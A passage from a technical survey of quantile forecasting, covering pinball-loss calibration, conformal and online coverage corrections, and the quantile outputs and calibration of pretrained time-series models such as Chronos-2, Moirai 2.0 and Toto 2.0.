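The main cause of the undercoverage is error in the estimated coefficients, which makes the forecast too low for some inputs and too high for others. These errors don't cancel in the coverage, because outcomes become rarer further out in the tail. Suppose the P90 forecast for a normal outcome is half a standard deviation too low for half the inputs and half a standard deviation too high for the rest. Coverage is 78% for the first half and 96% for the second, which averages 87%. Error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage,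 depending on the noise, but in this setting it is never large enough to reverse the undercoverage.

Their simulations with 100 inputs matched the theory closely. They also proved that, with far more inputs than examples and symmetric noise, gradient descent ends at a model that passes through every training outcome and has coverage close to 50% on new data, whatever the quantile level. Even a model trained to forecast the P99 then predicts something like the middle of the distribution.

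They trained a linear model and two networks, each with two hidden layers, at level 0.9 on real data. The table gives the coverage on held-out data for four of the six datasets.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Linear | Network, 64 units per layer | Network, 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| School achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
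| Medical spending | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |

The linear model's coverage is close to 90% on every dataset. Its largest shortfall is on the dataset with the most inputs per example, where the formula predicts 87.5%. The larger network did worse than the smaller one on every dataset. When Bai and colleagues froze all of the larger network's layers except the last, its coverage rose to between 88% and 90%, so the shortfall comes from how much of the network can adapt to the sample.

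A wrong model form could also cause under-coverage. To rule that out, they generated artificial outcomes from a fitted linear model for one medical dataset and repeated the linear regression on those. Coverage fell short by about the same amount as with the real outcomes. The theory covers only linear models with independent examples, so it doesn't give the size of the shortfall for a neural forecaster with millions of weights.

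### The case against the pinball loss

Chung and colleagues argue that the pinball loss is a poor objective for achieving calibration. They prove that for any model that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, another model has a lower pinball loss at every level on the same dataset but worse calibration.

The proof works by changing one forecast. Suppose a P90 forecast is 100 on each of ten days, nine outcomes are below it, and the tenth is 120. Coverage is exactly 90%, and the tenth day contributes a loss of 18. Raising that day's forecast to 125 cuts its loss to 0.5 but increases coverage to 100%.

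This result is limited because the change requires knowing the outcome, so it describes overfitting rather than a flaw in what the loss rewards on new data. No forecast has a lower expected loss than the true quantile, which is calibrated. The proof does show that a lower loss on a given sample is not evidence of better calibration. Chung and colleagues also show the effect outside the training sample, in a synthetic example where the pinball loss on test data kept falling while calibration got worse. The network's intervals ended up narrower than the true noise.

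They propose four methods. The first avoids the pinball loss. It trains a model to predict the mean, computes the quantiles of that model's errors within each neighbourhood of similar inputs, and trains a second model to predict those quantiles. Any kind of regression model works. Neighbourhoods become sparse when there are many input variables, so they didn't use this method on their largest problem.

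The second is a combined calibration loss. Its first term depends on the share of outcomes in a batch that are at or below their forecasts for level q. If the share is less than q, the term is the average distance by which outcomes exceed their forecasts, counting the others as zero. If the share is more than q, the term is the average distance by which outcomes fall below their forecasts, again counting the others as zero. If the share is exactly q, the term is zero. A second term penalises the width of the interval between levels q and 1 − q, but only when that interval covers too many outcomes. A weight between 0 and 1 balances the two terms. Without the width term, a model could predict the same quantile for every input, like the first forecaster in the shop.

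The third is the interval score, which Chung and colleagues present as better suited to central intervals:

width + (2 / β) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

This is 2/β times the sum of the two pinball losses from the previous section. Training on it therefore means training on the pinball loss with more weight on the tails, 4 for the ends of a 50% interval and 100 for those of a 98% interval.

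The last method, group batching, changes only which examples go into each training step. It sometimes sorts the examples by one input and uses consecutive runs as batches instead of drawing batches at random. Each of these batches contains similar cases, so the model's errors on one kind of input can't offset its errors on another.

They compared these with a network trained on the pinball loss at random levels, using eight standard regression datasets and networks with two layers of 64 units. The calibration error is the average gap over 99 levels, in percentage points, between the stated level and the observed coverage. The table shows its average over the eight datasets and how often each method also achieved a lower pinball loss than the network trained on that loss.

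| Method | Average calibration error | Datasets with a lower pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | 7.3 | – |
| Combined calibration loss | 5.5 | 0 of 8 |
| Interval score | 4.7 | 2 of 8 |
| Neighbourhood quantiles | 3.8 | 7 of 8 |

The combined loss improved calibration but gave a worse pinball loss on every dataset, so a shop whose costs follow the pinball loss would have done better with the ordinary network. The neighbourhood method achieved a lower pinball loss than the ordinary network, even though the network was trained to minimise that loss. On one dataset, the neighbourhood method's pinball loss was 0.004 and the network's was 0.070. This suggests that the problem was how direct training reached its solution on limited data, rather than the objective itself.

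The comparison also somewhat favours the new losses, because Chung and colleagues used group batching with the combined loss and the interval score but not with the pinball loss. In a separate test, adding group batching to the pinball network improved calibration on seven of the eight datasets. On the concrete strength dataset, the calibration error fell from 9.8 to 7.1 points.

They ran a larger test on plasma measurements from a fusion reactor, with 468 inputs, 100,000 training examples and ten quantities to predict. The pinball network's calibration error averaged 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the combined loss, which was better on eight of the ten quantities. The gap in calibration error was smaller than on the eight standard datasets. The pinball network had the narrowest 95% intervals on all ten quantities.

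### Conformalized quantile regression

Instead of changing the loss, a forecaster can train on it as usual and correct the coverage afterwards. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, combine quantile regression with conformal prediction, a way of building intervals from a model's errors on data it has not seen. For an 80% interval the steps are:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a held-out part.
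2. Fit a P10 and a P90 on the training part with any quantile method, such as a network trained on the pinball loss.
3. For each held-out example, calculate how far the outcome falls outside the interval. If it is inside, record its distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
4. Sort these m distances and take the one at rank 0.8 × (m + 1), rounded up.
5. Lower every future P10 and raise every future P90 by that amount. If it is negative, this narrows the interval.

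Here is an example with nine held-out days.

| Day | P10–P90 | Outcome | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–110 | 95 | −15 |
| 2 | 85–115 | 121 | 6 |
| 3 | 90–130 | 96 | −6 |
| 4 | 80–110 | 78 | 2 |
| 5 | 95–125 | 122 | −3 |
| 6 | 70–100 | 88 | −12 |
| 7 | 100–140 | 149 | 9 |
| 8 | 85–115 | 89 | −4 |
| 9 | 90–120 | 111 | −9 |

Only six of the nine outcomes fall inside their forecast intervals. The rank is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth smallest distance is 6, so the correction widens the interval by 6 at each end. If the model forecasts 85 to 120 for the next day, the corrected interval is 79 to 126.

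If the new day is of the same kind as the held-out days, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten distances. It is therefore at most the eighth smallest of the other nine with probability 8/10. In general, the coverage is at least the target and, if there are no ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(m + 1). This guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of outcomes, even if the original quantiles are bad, though bad quantiles make the corrected intervals wide. Extreme levels need more data, since a 99% interval requires at least 99 held-out outcomes.

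The condition is exchangeability, which means that every order of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Romano and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 11 datasets with 20 random splits each. Lengths are relative to the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, no correction | 88.51% | 1.49 |
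| Quantile network, corrected | 90.05% | 1.40 |
| Point forecast, conformal interval of fixed width | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Point forecast, conformal interval scaled by predicted error | 89.95% | 1.81 |

The corrected intervals were shorter than the uncorrected ones, although their networks trained on only half as much data. One reason is that Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels used to train the corrected networks and ended up with less extreme levels than the nominal ones. Quantile networks can also be less stable than the uncorrected average coverage of 88.51% suggests. Romano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks meant to cover 95% of outcomes covered between 95% and well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

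A single correction for both ends guarantees only the interval, so one end could miss 15% of outcomes and the other 5%. A separate correction for each end guarantees each quantile, which is what a shop ordering by the P90 needs. Using separate corrections raised the average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the method of Romano and colleagues typically gives tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression.

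The guarantee is marginal, so it holds over all days together but not necessarily on busy days. If the shop's forecaster issues 556.8 every day, coverage is already 90%, so the correction is about zero and the shop still runs out on one busy day in five. Adding one number to every forecast can remove a uniform error. For example, removing the second forecaster's 10-unit error lowers the expected loss from 4.05 to 3.51. But the correction can't make a model distinguish quiet days from busy ones. The shop could calculate a separate correction for each kind of day, but each would use half as many held-out outcomes.

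### Why time series break the guarantee

Days in a time series are not exchangeable, because sales grow, seasons change, and one week of poor forecasts often follows another. The forecasts a user cares about are also always for dates later than the data used to correct them.

Suppose a forecaster's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 during the held-out period. The correction then places the P90 about 12.8 units above the centre of the forecast. If the market becomes more volatile and the standard deviation doubles, that P90 covers only 74% of outcomes. More held-out data from the calm period would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the old distribution more precise.

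Multi-step forecasts add another problem, because 28-day forecasts from neighbouring origins cover mostly the same days. One unexpected jump in sales therefore causes many large errors, and a thousand such errors contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

### Correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive

Online correction gives up the assumption of a stable distribution and adjusts the forecast after each outcome instead. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès started this line of work in 2021. The simplest version is the quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, and which *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* describes and extends. The tracker keeps an offset θ and adds it to each forecast. With a learning rate η, it changes the offset after each outcome by

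+η q when the outcome is above the adjusted forecast

−η (1 − q) when the outcome is at or below it

At level 0.9 with η = 10, each miss raises the offset by 9 and each covered outcome lowers it by 1, so the moves balance when one outcome in ten is a miss. Each update is a gradient descent step on the pinball loss for one example, with the offset as the only parameter and a learning rate that never falls to zero. In the volatile market above, with coverage at 74%, the offset would at first rise by an average of 10 × (0.90 − 0.74) = 1.6 units a day, then more slowly as coverage recovers.

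The proof of long-run coverage takes one line. After T steps the offset has moved by η × (qT − number of outcomes covered), so the gap between q and the observed coverage is the total movement divided by ηT. The offset can't run away if the original forecast's errors have a limit R, because once it is large enough every outcome is covered and it must fall. Starting from an offset of zero, the gap is at most

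(R + η) / (η T)

If errors never exceed 100 and η = 10, the observed coverage is within 11 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.1 points after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks.

But it says nothing about any particular week, and it holds even if the original forecast is always zero.

A forecaster with several levels needs one offset for each, and separate trackers often produce crossed quantiles. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani prove in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* that fixing the crossings by sorting the adjusted forecasts before issuing them can destroy the coverage guarantee, and so can isotonic projection. This happens because each tracker still updates on its own adjusted forecast instead of the issued one. Suppose the adjusted P50 and P90 are 12 and 10, and projection turns them into 11 and 11. If the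 outcome is 11.5, the P50 tracker moves down because 12 covered the outcome, although the issued forecast of 11 was too low.

Their method, MultiQT, keeps the unordered offsets hidden, issues the projected forecasts, and updates the hidden offsets according to whether the issued forecasts covered the outcome. In the example, both issued forecasts missed, so with η = 1 the hidden values rise to 12.5 and 10.9. If the original forecasts stay the same, the next issued P50 and P90 are both 11.7. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that each level's coverage then approaches its target, though their bound on the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, not 1/T.

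For forecasts several steps ahead, MultiQT updates from the most recent forecast whose outcome is available. A four-week-ahead forecast, for example, has no outcome until after three more weekly forecasts have gone out. The guarantee still holds, but the bound loosens as the delay grows.

They also bound the loss of accuracy. With a suitable learning rate, the average pinball loss of the corrected forecasts exceeds that of the original forecasts by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over time. The two guarantees favour different learning rates, because a larger η corrects coverage faster but changes the forecasts more. In their experiments they set η to a tenth of the 90th percentile of the absolute errors over the last 50 steps, which favours coverage.

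One experiment used weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the 50 US states, which 15 teams submitted during the pandemic for one to four weeks ahead at 23 quantile levels. MultiQT lowered every team's average calibration error at every horizon, in most cases to nearly zero, while the pinball loss hardly changed and often fell slightly. Another experiment used day-ahead forecasts of wind and solar power at 490 sites in Texas, at 99 quantile levels. The original wind forecasts were mostly too high, and the solar intervals were far too narrow. MultiQT corrected both problems, and it clearly lowered the pinball loss for solar power because the original solar forecasts were so badly calibrated.

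These corrections still target coverage over all days together. In the shop with quiet and busy days, a tracker added to the constant forecast would hold coverage near 90%, but demand would still exceed the P90 mainly on busy days. Separate offsets for quiet and busy days would give each kind of day its own long-run guarantee, but each offset would be updated on only half the days, so the same bound would take twice as long to reach.

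## 2024 to 2026: quantile outputs in pretrained forecasting models

The networks in the earlier sections were each trained on one dataset, such as one retailer's products, and a new dataset needed a new network. A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, is trained once on a large and varied collection of series. It can then forecast a series it has never seen, using only that series' history as input. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0, for example, was trained on 36 million series with about 295 billion observations. In *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*, Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026) name Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai, TiRex and Toto among the main families.

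Most of these models split the history into patches, and the survey *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two ways to forecast from these patches. An encoder-only model receives the history followed by blank patches and fills in all the blanks at once. A decoder-only model predicts the next patch from the patches before it, and can repeat this to forecast further ahead.

The pinball loss alone does not explain why pretrained models beat earlier networks. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), the extended report on Amazon's model, compares it with models trained separately for each of the 100 tasks in the fev-bench benchmark. Of those models, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which also trains on the pinball loss, made the best quantile forecasts. Chronos-2's skill score, the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeats the last season, was 15.1 points higher.

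### Four kinds of output

Pretrained models differ in what their last layer produces.

| Output | Examples | Training loss | How to get a P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | Moirai 1.0, Toto 1.0 | Negative log-likelihood | Calculate it or draw samples |
| Probabilities of value bins | Chronos | Cross-entropy | Draw samples |
| Quantiles | Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, Toto 2.0 | Pinball loss | Read it off, if the model has that level |
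| Samples | Sundial | Flow matching | Draw many samples |

The first Chronos, which Amazon released in 2024, rescales a series, sorts the values into about 4,000 bins, and learns to predict the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. The forecast can have any shape, including two separate peaks. But the model's cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin. If the outcome is 100, a forecast that puts most of its probability on 101 gets the same loss as one that puts it on 500, as long as both give the bin for 100 the same probability. The pinball loss increases with the distance between the predicted quantile and the outcome.

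### Three families that switched

In late 2024, Amazon replaced Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, which reads patches and outputs quantiles for many future steps at once. According to the launch post, available as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Fast and accurate zero-shot forecasting with Chronos-Bolt and AutoGluon* (2024), the main benefits were speed and memory, with the new models up to 250 times faster and using up to 20 times less memory. The 205-million-parameter version was also more accurate than the largest original Chronos. The patches, output and decoding changed together, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

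Chronos-2 kept the quantile output and added more levels. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) explain in the first *Chronos-2* report that they chose extreme levels to cover rare events, for uses such as anomaly detection. The 2026 version adds that a quantile head doesn't force the forecast into a fixed shape such as the normal distribution.

Salesforce's Moirai 1.0 output a mixture of distributions and typically drew 100 samples per step. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, found that the mixture worked less well in practice and complicated both the model and its training. They also note that likelihood training can become unstable when the data contain outliers. Their report is the most useful of the three for judging the loss because they changed one part of the model at a time. Scores are relative to the seasonal repeat forecast, and lower is better. MASE is the scaled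 absolute error of the point forecast.

| Change | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| Decoder-only design | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Pinball loss instead of likelihood | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| New decoding method | 0.736 | 0.533 |

Switching to the pinball loss lowered the MASE by 12% and the CRPS by 5%. The larger gain on the MASE is plausible, since the pinball loss at level 0.5 is half the absolute error. Liu and colleagues call the loss change the largest single improvement, which is true for the MASE, but the new data lowered the CRPS more. In their abstract, they attribute most of the gains to the decoder-only design and the new decoding method, which the table doesn't support either.

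Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, switched to quantile outputs because the mixture of Student-t distributions used in Toto 1.0 failed at larger model sizes. *Toto 2.0* reports that the mixture became numerically unstable when the network's internal values were large, and that it diverged when predictions approached zero because of the variance term in its normalisation.

Small variances are dangerous partly because they allow large gradients. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and scale σ, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the centre can reach 1.15/σ. When σ is 0.001, a slightly wrong forecast can produce a gradient above 1,000. By contrast, the gradient of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

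A drawback of the bounded gradient is that it doesn't show how wrong a forecast is. Datadog therefore also changed the optimiser from AdamW to NorMuon, which balances the size of updates across the neurons of a layer. AdamW sets each weight's step mainly from how much its gradient varies, and Datadog's researchers suggest that the pinball loss may leave it little variation to use.

After these changes, Toto improved steadily as it grew from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with only minor exceptions. A quantile head doesn't guarantee this, as Moirai 2.0 has one and its CRPS worsened from 0.516 with 11 million parameters to 0.530 with 305 million. Wen and colleagues tested a plain transformer with patches and quantile outputs and found that more varied training data helped more than a larger model.

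### The shared objective

With small variations, these models minimise

loss = (1 / (|O| × |Q|)) × Σ over observed targets in O, Σ over levels in Q, of L(y, ŷ)

where O is the set of target values that the model has to predict and that someone actually recorded, Q is the set of quantile levels, and L is the pinball loss. The outcomes are usually on a normalised scale.

The average leaves missing values out of both the sum and the count. In the three-step example from the section on multi-step losses, the losses summed over the three quantile levels were 4, 7 and 27 for the three steps. If the second outcome is missing, the average is (4 + 27) / (2 × 3) = 5.2. Dividing by all nine positions would give 3.4, as if the forecast for the missing day had been perfect.

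A decoder-only model makes a forecast after every patch, so a series of 128 patches gives 127 forecasts to learn from in one pass. MQ-RNN's forking-sequences scheme uses the same idea. Moirai 1.0 hid about 15% of the patches and learned only from predicting them. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for changing the design.

Chronos-2 sums the losses over quantile levels instead of averaging them. It also takes related series, such as prices or weather, as input and leaves those with known future values out of the loss. In its final stage of training, ci-proto, a family of models from November 2026, divides each group's loss by the current size of that loss, so that easy and hard series count more equally (*Time Flies When You Parallelise*, 2026). No group can get more than four times the weight of a group with the median loss.

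This weighting is more likely to distort the forecasts than a fixed weight per series. A group with a surprising outcome has a high loss and therefore gets a low weight, so surprising outcomes count for less than they should. This could make the outer quantiles too narrow. The effect would be smaller in groups with many outcomes, because one surprise changes their average loss less.

### Level grids and missing tails

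Most of these models output the nine deciles.

| Model | Maker | Quantile levels |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | NXAI | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Salesforce | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |
| ci-proto | Continuous Intelligence | 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, …, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 (21 levels) |
| Granite PatchTST-FM-r1 | IBM | 99 levels |

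The quantile levels for TimesFM-3 come from *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), an independent test of the model, and those for the Granite model come from IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*. Mistral's Timestral and The Forecasting Company's t0 also output quantiles. TimesFM-3, Timestral and t0 were probably trained with the pinball loss, but their quantile outputs don't prove it.

The benchmarks give model developers little reason to add quantile levels. GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks, scores only the nine deciles, so the accuracy of a model's P99 forecast doesn't affect its score.

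A decile model's highest output is the P90, so anyone who needs a P99 from it has to extrapolate. For normally distributed demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, the P80 is 516.8, the P90 is 525.6 and the P99 is 546.5. The table shows four ways to estimate the P99 from perfect deciles. The last column repeats the calculation for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A correct P99 would have 1% in both of the last two columns.

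| Method | P99 forecast for demand | Demand above the forecast | Heavy-tailed outcomes above the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the P90 | 525.6 | 10% | 10% |
| Extend a straight line from P80 through P90 | 533.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Exponential tail fitted to P80 and P90 | 554.9 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Normal curve through P50 and P90 | 546.5 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Extrapolating with a normal curve is exact for normal demand, but heavy-tailed demand exceeds the extrapolated quantile almost three times as often as it should. Extrapolation therefore requires an assumption about the distribution's shape, which a quantile head was meant to avoid. A model trained at level 0.99 can instead learn the tail from data, though this is hard because few outcomes fall beyond that level.

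### Forecasts longer than the output

Chronos-2 outputs at most 1,024 steps at once, but a two-day forecast at one-minute intervals has 2,880. To forecast further, a model has to use its own forecasts as history. However, it outputs several quantiles for each step, and the history can hold only one value per step.

The simplest choice is the median, which keeps the centre of the forecast reasonable but discards the uncertainty. For example, the earlier series starts at 100 and has random daily changes with a standard deviation of 10. A model that forecasts it perfectly, 32 days at a time, gives a P90 of 172.5 for day 32. If the model then treats the median, 100, as the actual value for day 32, its P90 for day 33 drops to 112.8, while the correct P90 is 173.6. *Toto 2.0* offers this method, applied in blocks, for very long horizons. Datadog used it to test whether the model could continue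 a repeating pattern, but used a single pass for its benchmark entries.

Liu and colleagues' Moirai 2.0 instead makes nine copies of the history, appends a different forecast decile to each, and forecasts nine deciles from each copy. It then takes the deciles of the resulting 81 values as the forecast for the next step, and repeats. In their ablation, this lowered the CRPS from 0.553 to 0.533.

Liu and colleagues' claim that the procedure preserves the uncertainty is only partly true. Here are the P90s for the same series when the model forecasts one day at a time.

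| Day | True P90 | Feeding back the median | Branching on nine deciles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112.8 | 112.8 | 112.8 |
| 2 | 118.1 | 112.8 | 113.7 |
| 3 | 122.2 | 112.8 | 115.5 |
| 28 | 167.8 | 112.8 | 115.5 |

The intervals from branching stop widening after the third day. The nine deciles include nothing beyond the P10 and the P90, so each round leaves out the largest moves, which eventually cancels the uncertainty added by the new day. Moirai 2.0 forecasts several patches at a time, so it needs far fewer rounds than this example. Still, it ranked fourth on GIFT-Eval at short horizons but eighth at long ones, and narrow intervals may be part of the reason.

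Sampling avoids this problem if the samples include the tails. The model draws a random value from its forecast, adds it to the history and continues, as DeepAR does. Before it can sample, a decile model has to interpolate between its levels and guess the tails. Sampling also takes many passes through the model.

For some series, the ci-proto models add up changes without any feedback. If a series has a strong trend and the horizon is at most 48 steps, they forecast the change at each step. They add up the median changes, but they combine the distances between the median and another quantile by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, the P90 of each daily change is 12.8 above its median, so the P90 for day 2 is

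100 + √(12.8² + 12.8²) = 118.1

which is correct. The rule is exact only if the changes are independent and normally distributed, so ci-proto also applies two constants, fitted on validation data, that adjust the width.

### Forecasting in one pass

Many recent models avoid feeding forecasts back in as inputs by producing the whole horizon at once. Encoder-only models such as Chronos-2 do this naturally. Decoder-only models can learn it through contiguous patch masking, a training method that came from TiRex. During training, the model learns to fill in random runs of masked patches. To forecast, it fills in the future as another masked run. TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 both work this way.

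Toto 2.0 forecasts 1,024 steps in one forward pass, whereas Toto 1.0 needed up to 16. Datadog found that single-pass forecasts were stable up to about 768 steps on synthetic signals.

According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), blanked values look like missing data, and the model can't use them as context for later forecasts. Timestral therefore keeps the full history in its input and adds separate forecast tokens that read from it.

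*Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (Yehya, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-pass encoder with a decoder that forecasts patch by patch. Both models had quantile outputs and were trained on the same mixture of data for the same number of steps. The encoder did best with patches of 8 time steps, the smallest in the main comparison. The decoder did best overall with patches of 64, although patches of 128 most often gave its best results on medium and long horizons.

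One likely reason is that larger patches require fewer rounds of feedback. A 720-step forecast takes 45 rounds with patches of 16 but only 6 with patches of 128. The experiment can't confirm this because patch size also changed how finely the decoder read the history. The best encoder was more accurate than the best decoder but took about eight times as much computing power to train.

### Standings in late 2026

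The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) compares the leading pretrained models as of September 2026. The GIFT-Eval scores are errors relative to the seasonal repeat baseline, so TimesFM-3's CRPS of 0.456 is 54% lower than the baseline's. The fev-bench scores are skill scores based on quantile loss, so higher is better. The GIFT-Eval scores for Chronos-2 are calculated from the skill scores in the 2025 report.

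| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | 0.486 | 0.698 | 47.3% |

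The Granite model here is larger than r1, which has about 260 million parameters, so it may not have the same 99 levels.

In October, Mistral reported that Timestral, with 209 million parameters, ranked first on GIFT-Eval, on fev-bench and on TIME, a newer benchmark built from fresh data. In November, the largest ci-proto model, with 167 million parameters, ranked first on fev-bench. The smallest ci-proto model, with 3.5 million parameters, had a lower average quantile loss on fev-bench than TimesFM-3.

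The top models have similar average scores, but their relative performance varies a lot between tasks. TimesFM-3 leads t0-beta on both benchmarks, yet t0-beta had the lower quantile loss on 25 of the 100 fev-bench tasks. Forecasters should test several models on their own data.

The scores also depend on adjustments that makers apply to finished forecasts. Besides sorting crossed quantiles, many average forecasts of the original series and the same series with its sign reversed. The P90 of the original corresponds to the negated P10 of the reversed series. If the model forecasts a P90 of 112 for the original and a P10 of −116 for the reversed series, the final P90 is (112 + 116) / 2 = 114. TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, Timestral and t0 do this. Several models also replace negative forecasts with zero if the history has no negative values, and some round to whole numbers if the history is all whole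 numbers.

All the models in the table output quantiles, so their ranking can't show whether quantiles are the best output. Both benchmarks also score forecasts by pinball loss at the deciles, which is close to what most of these models minimise in training, so models trained on a different loss are at a disadvantage.

### The case for other outputs

Sundial, a pretrained model from 2025, generates samples by flow matching. Training draws a straight path from a random number to an actual outcome. If the random number is −1 and the outcome is 3, the point a quarter of the way along is 0, and the network learns to predict +4 there, the change over the full path. Many paths pass through the same point, so the network learns their average direction. To forecast, it moves fresh random numbers step by step in the learned directions, and each one leads to a different plausible future.

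The predicted distribution can have any shape, and the user can estimate any quantile by drawing enough samples. Because the network generates many steps together, a sample can also reflect how those steps depend on each other, which separate daily quantiles can't.

In the comparison by Ansari and colleagues in 2025, Sundial's results depended on the benchmark. Scores are skill on the quantile loss.

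| Benchmark | Sundial | Chronos-Bolt | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 44.1% | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| fev-bench | 33.4% | 38.9% | 47.3% |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 24.1% | 39.3% | 46.6% |

Sundial was also slower, with a median runtime on fev-bench of 35.6 seconds against 1.0 for Chronos-Bolt, though the leaderboard's runtimes don't all come from the same hardware. The three models also differ in size, data and design, so the results don't show that flow matching is a worse way to learn a distribution. The main reason to prefer samples is that they can capture the relation between forecast steps, which none of these scores measures.

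An implicit quantile network, as in Aurora-X, keeps the pinball loss and lets the user request any level, so there is no need to extrapolate from deciles. Its forecasts for different steps are still separate. A fitted distribution also gives every level, and can directly give the probability of passing a threshold, as long as its shape suits the data. Besher and colleagues compared several kinds of probabilistic forecaster on single series, groups of related series and spatial data, and found that none was best on all three.

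## 2025 to 2026: how well calibrated the pretrained models are

The leaderboards score forecasts by quantile loss, which rewards accuracy and calibration together, but a supplier who promises to meet demand on nine days out of ten needs to know the P90's coverage separately. Pretrained models are trained on so much data that they should be less prone to the overfitting that narrows other networks' intervals. But they forecast series they have never seen, and good coverage on the training data doesn't guarantee good coverage on a new shop's sales.

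Two studies from 2026 measured that coverage on many kinds of data. The first found pretrained models well calibrated, but the second found widespread errors. Their results are more similar than their conclusions suggest, because the second study also counted errors that cancel out in an average.

### Five models and two baselines

In *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. All five output quantiles and are trained with the quantile loss, though TimesFM's objective also includes squared error. They compared these models with ARIMA, a classical method that predicts each value from recent values and forecast errors, and N-BEATS, which they trained separately on each dataset. Every forecast covered 64 steps.

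Their calibration error is the average, over the nine deciles, of the absolute difference between the stated level and the share of outcomes at or below the forecast. If 16% of outcomes fall at or below the P10 forecast, for example, the difference at that level is 6 percentage points. The error is 0 for perfect coverage and 50 points if every outcome lies on the same side of all nine forecasts.

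| Dataset | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Walmart sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| New York crime reports, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

Outside the patent data, 20 of the 25 results for pretrained models are at or below 5 points. Adler and colleagues also checked whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide by comparing the coverage of the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals with those percentages. On the first five datasets, the average shortfall or excess was about 6 points at most, except for YingLong's heart-rate intervals, which fell 10.5 points short. None of the five models was consistently over-confident across datasets.

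Every method did poorly on the patent counts. Chronos-Bolt's calibration error there was 17.6 points, yet the coverage of its intervals was only 2.8 points too low. This can happen when all nine quantiles are too low or all are too high, because the shares of outcomes below the P10 and below the P90 then shift in the same direction and the share between them hardly changes. The model probably misjudged the level of these series more than their variability.

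The comparison with ARIMA overstates the pretrained models' advantage. Adler and colleagues also tested every method on pure normal noise, where a fitted ARIMA model should give almost exact intervals. Their ARIMA intervals were twice as wide as the correct ones, which suggests an error in the calculation. In *Foundation or Formula?*, which used simulated series, automatic ARIMA's 80% intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes on average, about as close to 80% as those of the best pretrained models.

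N-BEATS is the more informative baseline because it was also trained with the quantile loss. Adler and colleagues tried a normal likelihood when tuning it, but the quantile loss did better on every dataset. N-BEATS was still clearly worse calibrated than the pretrained models. It had only about 700 time steps per series to learn from, so the gap is more likely due to the amount and variety of training data than to the loss.

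### Swapping the output layer

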